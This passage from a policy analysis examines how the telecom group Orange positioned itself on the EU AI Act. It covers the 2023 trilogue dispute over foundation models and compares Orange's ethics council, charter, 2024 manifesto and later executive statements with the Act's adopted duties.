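### The trilogue dispute

The trilogue negotiators began with a Council text that regulated general-purpose AI systems that companies might put to high-risk uses, and a Parliament text that regulated the underlying models. The Council had adopted its version before the debate about ChatGPT had fully developed. By autumn 2023 Spain, which then chaired the Council, was working on a compromise with heavier duties for the most powerful models.

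On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, opposing "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division of the models into two tiers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Each developer would have to publish a model card describing what the model can do, its limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An EU body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but they might follow after an observation period if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem.

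Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn and reported that a compromise based on tiers seemed less likely. Three days earlier, Benifei had said that negotiators might break the deadlock by leaving the details to later implementing acts, though this was not the outcome he wanted.

Vranken writes that O played a key role in pushing the French government towards this position, so at least one person promoted both the June letter and the November paper. However, the letter's English text calls for enforced safety testing, while the governments wanted to begin without penalties. A signatory of the letter could therefore reject the paper, and Orange's origins as a state operator do not mean it shared France's position.

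In the same month, DigitalEurope, an association of technology companies, and its national counterparts supported limiting the rules on foundation models to transparency. They also objected that nobody could measure which models were "very capable" or "high-impact". The signatories were all associations, so Orange was not among them. The *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) proposed rules on general-purpose AI only where companies used it in high-risk applications, and called compulsory external testing of all models unworkable. Its text names no companies, so it is not evidence of Orange's view.

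Opponents of self-regulation responded quickly. The science and democracy group Atomium organised an open letter of 26 November to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy (Euronews, 2023). The next day, Le Monde published an appeal by fourteen AI specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023), *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*. They warned that European manufacturers could be left solely responsible for unreliable models while the models' makers escaped responsibility. They also thought that compliance would serve as a mark of trust and so give Europe's new model developers an advantage. The June signatories had predicted the opposite, and neither side offered much evidence for its forecast.

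Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* also objected to voluntary codes because companies can leave them, as X, formerly Twitter, left the EU's code on disinformation. This is a serious weakness for a company that buys AI, because it may have designed a product around information that the supplier is free to stop providing.

### The adopted rules for general-purpose models

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the other governments a draft that kept legal duties but let companies use codes of practice to show compliance. The draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), required evaluation and documentation of every general-purpose model. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

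The December agreement lowered that threshold to 10²⁵, which brought in models trained with a tenth of the computing power, but it required evaluation only of models with systemic risk. The European Commission estimates that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros and says that only a handful of companies develop such models. Hacker thought the threshold was still too high. In December 2023 he knew of only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini and one or two others above it, and he wanted 10²⁴, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. A count of operations is easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computing. The Act therefore also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

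The table compares the June letter's requests with the law as adopted in 2024.

| Request | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No heavy rules on models regardless of use | Article 53 covers models whatever their use, but has far fewer duties than Article 28b. The heavier ones in Article 55 apply only to models with systemic risk | Partly met |
| Only broad principles in law | The Act lists specific duties and leaves the detail to codes of practice under Article 56 | Partly met |
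| A dedicated expert body at EU level | The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises model providers with advice from a panel of independent scientists | Largely met |
| Rules that can adapt quickly | Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act | Largely met |
| Safety testing of new models | Article 55 requires it only for models with systemic risk | Partly met |
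| Standard labelling of AI-generated content | Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marking | Met |
| A level playing field with the United States | The rules bind American providers that sell in the EU, but there is no joint framework | Partly met |

The signatories got much of what they wanted, although the French, German and Italian governments had far more influence on the result than any letter. The codes are voluntary, but providers must still meet the duties. Chambers and Partners gives the maximum fine for a model provider as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

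For a company that mainly uses other companies' models, Article 53(1)(b) is the most valuable provision. It requires a model's maker to explain the model's capabilities and limits to those who build AI systems on it. BlueSoft can rely on this for its CV tool, but an Orange company that only uses the finished tool cannot, and must get its information from BlueSoft. Under Recital 109, a company that fine-tunes a model should have a model provider's duties only for its own changes, which removes most of the risk in Parliament's "specialise" clause.

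Article 53(2) exempts the maker of an open-source model from documenting it for the companies that build on it, unless the model poses systemic risk. An operator that chooses an exempt model can run and test it on its own servers, but has no legal right to the documentation that the maker of a closed model must provide.

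## What Orange published in its own name

Orange was involved in EU discussions of AI ethics well before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from business, universities and civil society to its High-Level Expert Group on AI. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) lists Orange among the companies with a member in the group.

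In an interview with two of its staff, published before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Orange names that member as Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière, by then chief executive of Orange Europe. The interview dates her membership to 2016, which can't be right. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the call for applications went out in March 2018 and the group planned its first meeting for 27 June. Orange's *Transparency at every step* also contains a doubtful date. It puts the signing of an international charter for inclusive AI in 2025, whereas Université de Lorraine's *3 Questions to Sabine Martin, Orange Regional Director for Lorraine* gives 21 April 2020.

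The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence worked until July 2020. It wrote ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The European Commission credits this work with informing its White Paper on AI and guiding the legislation that followed, though the guidelines had no legal force. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) left members free to disagree on specific points, so the guidelines, like the telecom associations' papers, may not reflect each member's position.

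In a 2019 article for Orange Business, its head of innovation, Raluca Cousson-Postoarca, wrote that the guidelines were not binding but would influence EU legislators. In the 2025 interview, Roxane Adle-Aiguier, who manages the work of Orange's ethics council, said the expert group and a contribution to the White Paper had helped the company anticipate the Act. She did not say what Orange had asked for in that contribution.

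### The ethics council

Orange set up its Data and AI Ethics Council on 23 March 2021, four weeks before the Commission proposed the Act. The council has eleven outside members, most of them academics in law, philosophy, management or computer science. Orange's *Ethical AI, our signature* lists ten of the eleven members announced in 2021. One of them, Françoise Soulié Fogelman, also sat on the Commission's expert group.

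The members' public opinions don't indicate the company's position, since two of the current members took different sides in the 2023 dispute over foundation models. Anne Bouverot, a former head of the GSMA, signed the same June letter as Heydemann. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor, co-wrote the November appeal in Le Monde for binding rules.

Employees, customer representatives and people outside the company may bring cases to the council, but its advice does not bind Orange. Its recommendations go to Orange's Executive Committee for approval. Stéphane Richard, then chief executive, was the council's first chairman. By November 2022 Michaël Trabbia, the chief technology and innovation officer, chaired it on delegated authority. Orange calls the council independent. The word fairly describes the members' careers, but it is less convincing for the council as a body, because an Orange executive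 chaired it and the Executive Committee decided what to do with its advice.

The council studied seven uses of an image-recognition product that Orange Business sells, wrote recommendations for customer-service jobs and reviewed the group's internal guidelines. Adle-Aiguier described the council's approval of the product as an advantage with customers. She did not mention any project that the council had stopped or substantially changed, so its influence is hard to judge.

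Orange's *Le Conseil d'Ethique de la Data et de l'IA* defines the council's task as an ethical framework "excluding regulatory obligations", so the council does not check whether, for example, a recruitment tool complies with the AI Act. Adle-Aiguier nevertheless said that Orange created the council partly to prepare its businesses for the Act. These statements can both be true, because the ethics work left Orange with trained staff and risk procedures that its lawyers could later use.

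### The charter beside the law

The council drafted an ethics charter, which Orange announced on 15 November 2022, the date on Orange's *Press Kit* (2022). It applies to the whole group, including subsidiaries outside the EU, and has six principles:

- contributing to the environment and to social wellbeing
- respecting people's autonomy and needs, under human supervision
- fairness, diversity and non-discrimination
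- privacy and careful management of data
- robustness and security suited to each system
- clear communication about what an AI system is for, with a clear chain of responsibility

The principles in Orange's charter closely follow the expert group's seven requirements but merge transparency and accountability into one. Orange (2022) acknowledges in the charter that it drew on European and international recommendations. The charter does not mention the proposed AI Act, which was then about a year and a half old.

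Much of the charter describes what Orange already had in place, such as its plan to be carbon neutral by 2040 and its seat on the board of the Global Network Initiative, which defends free expression and privacy. The new commitments are mostly procedural. Orange promises to turn the principles into working rules suited to each country, give its subsidiaries tools and training, track the results and report them to the council. The charter sets no deadlines or minimum standards for these steps.

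The table sets three of the principles beside the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems on the same subjects.

| Subject | Orange's charter | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI should respect people's autonomy and work under their supervision | Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign trained people with the authority to do so |
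| Robustness | Orange checks its AI systems according to needs and risks | Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions |
| Transparency | Orange aims to be open with customers about the purpose of its AI | Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Article 86 gives many of them a right to an explanation |

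The charter is weakest on human oversight. Under that heading, Orange promises to promote technology that preserves people's autonomy, especially at work, and then mentions the 34,000 employees who build, supervise and maintain its networks. Supervising a network is different from a recruiter having the power to overrule a CV-ranking tool. On transparency, the explanatory text mentions only customers, although job applicants may have more to lose from a bad automated assessment.

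The charter contains no penalties and gives job applicants no procedure for complaints. The only outside check it mentions is GEEIS-AI, a gender-equality and diversity label that Orange obtained in 2020, which cannot show that a system is secure or that staff can override it. Under the Act, a national authority can demand documents from the company, order it to correct or withdraw a system, and fine it. An applicant who thinks a recruitment tool broke the rules can complain to that authority.

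The difference is smaller before a system goes into use. For most Annex III systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside inspector. The provider faces legal risk later, if an authority investigates.

The charter covers more than the Act in some respects, since it applies to Orange's African subsidiaries, to ordinary AI that the Act barely regulates, and to environmental effects. It has been in place since 2022, while the Act's high-risk duties for recruitment and credit-scoring tools do not apply until December 2027. Data-protection and discrimination law already apply to these tools, but until then the charter is Orange's main published commitment on their oversight and robustness.

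In *Ethical AI, our signature*, Orange presents this history as proof that with the Act "regulation is catching up to the commitments we've already made." That claim is defensible for the principles but wrong for the duties, because the charter has nothing like the Act's requirements to keep logs, register systems or report serious incidents. Orange also claims that all its new AI products follow the charter, but does not explain how it checks this. Adle-Aiguier was more careful in the interview, calling Orange's existing procedures a head start and saying its staff would still have to adapt to the details of the regulation.

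### The 2024 manifesto

Orange's clearest statement about the AI Act as a law is in its manifesto for the EU institutions' 2024–2029 term. In a section on the data economy, Orange (2024) supports the Commission's initiatives to create a clear legal framework and names the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and the AI Act from the previous term. It asks for the rules on data and AI to be implemented in a fully harmonised way that also helps an innovative European industry to grow.

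Orange supports the Act in general terms, endorsing the framework to which it belongs without discussing any of the Act's articles. The request for uniform implementation makes sense for a group that operates in eight European countries, and the telecom associations had made the same request in 2021. "Innovation-friendly" is much vaguer. It could mean more sandboxes, lenient guidelines or slow enforcement, and Orange does not say which.

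Orange's brochure, which is about forty pages long, mentions the Act only in one paragraph, a margin note and a line in the summary. None of its fifteen numbered proposals is about AI. Orange gives far more space to telecom mergers. It supports its case by noting that Europe had 45 large mobile groups in 2023 against eight in the United States, and that European operators' return on capital fell from 9.1% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2022. It wants competition officials to give more weight to investment when they assess a merger, and suggests separating the team that investigates a merger from the body that decides on it. Other proposals concern submarine cables, radio frequencies and payments from the platforms that generate most network traffic.

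Orange asked the EU to repeal the ePrivacy Directive, which sets special privacy rules for telecom operators, and to amend a draft regulation on patents. It also complained about reporting duties and wanted the Commission's planned 25% cut to extend to the rules on sustainability reporting and green finance. The AI Act was not among the laws it wanted repealed or amended, or among the reporting rules it wanted cut.

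One explanation is that Orange found the Act acceptable. Another is that Parliament and Council had only just finished it, so a demand to reopen it had little chance, while merger policy was open to change and worth more money to the company. The manifesto fits both explanations, so it is good evidence that the Act was a low priority for Orange in 2024 but weaker evidence that Orange was content with it.

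### Statements since adoption

Orange later signed the voluntary pledges of the AI Pact, through which companies prepare for the Act before its duties apply. All signatories promise to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and train staff. The European Commission says the pledges are not legally binding. It celebrated the first signatories in September 2024 and now lists more than 230 companies, without the dates they joined. More than half made further pledges, such as on human oversight, but the list does not show whether Orange did.

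The list also includes Deutsche Telekom and Airbus, whose leaders backed the June 2023 letter, and Telefónica, Vodafone and Telecom Italia, three large operators whose chief executives did not sign it. Critics of the draft were evidently willing to join, which is unsurprising because a company that expects to obey a law benefits from preparing early, whatever it thinks of the law. Companies could also use the Pact to ask for changes. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, feedback from the Pact informed the proposal to simplify the Act.

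Bruno Zerbib, then head of Orange's innovation division, wrote his article for The European Files, a policy magazine, as the Act was "entering its implementation phase". He did not ask for any change to the Act, but he repeated the manifesto's request for harmonised rules, arguing that differences between member states make it harder for a multinational to launch the same service across Europe. He also wanted public support for edge computing, which processes data close to the user, through a European programme that allows governments to subsidise joint industrial projects. He named one technical risk, that AI systems make things up, and concluded that companies should test them thoroughly before wide use.

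The company's most detailed comments on compliance come from an article by Muriel Moënza, the AI ethics officer of Orange Business. She writes that the Act requires significant organisational changes, including teams that combine legal, technical and compliance staff. Orange Business has set up a body that rates the risk of each AI project and a committee for difficult cases. Rating risk in this way is closer to what the Act requires than anything in the charter, because a company must classify a system before it can know which duties apply. The article is partly promotional and ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team. In it, Moënza warns of "significant fines" and describes stricter regulation as "a real business opportunity, not a hurdle". She gives no figure for the cost of compliance.

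Heydemann sounded very different on 16 April 2026, when she testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. She called the accumulation of reporting and compliance duties one of the most harmful forms of structural dependence (official record, Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Christel Heydemann*, 2026). Her examples were laws on sustainability, cybersecurity, financial resilience and pay transparency. She did not name the AI Act, although the EU was about to amend it.

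She did speak about AI rules in general, arguing that regulations that differ from one member state to another must not keep European companies from adopting AI. She said Orange could cope with the differences at a cost, but a small AI company might find it easier to start in one European country and then leave for the United States. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that the GDPR did not seem very fragmented in practice, Heydemann answered that the French data-protection authority interpreted it more strictly than others did. If she is right, the example matters for the AI Act, which is also a single regulation that national authorities will enforce.

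### The later texts and the 2023 letter

Heydemann signed the ethics charter in November 2022 and the open letter seven months later. The two are compatible, since a company can accept human oversight as a principle and still object to a particular law. The charter covers how Orange uses AI, while the letter mainly concerns the duties of companies that make foundation models.

The manifesto is harder to reconcile with the letter, because both are about legislation but their tones are very different. The letter attacked Parliament's draft, while the manifesto concerned the adopted text, which had far fewer duties for most foundation models. Someone who disliked the draft could therefore accept the final Act without changing their mind. Their purposes also differed, because in June 2023 the signatories could still hope to alter the text, while a year later a company could only influence how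 the authorities applied it.

In 2026 Heydemann repeated some of the letter's concerns, warning about AI companies leaving Europe and about technological sovereignty. She told the inquiry that Europe's digital independence would depend on its command of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The evidence fits a steady view better than a change of mind, but it is too thin to rule out that she came to like the Act more, or less, than she had expected.

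Orange's statements conflict more over costs. If Orange was ahead of the law, as it tells customers and recruits, complying should cost it relatively little, and its chief executive had less reason to sign a letter about disproportionate costs. She may have signed on behalf of European developers such as Mistral, or the claim to be ahead may be partly marketing. Moënza's "business opportunity" is also hard to reconcile with the handicap that Heydemann described to the inquiry, although she was talking about other laws. Orange Business has a different interest from the group as a whole, because it can sell help to customers who find regulation difficult, while the group has to pay for its own compliance.
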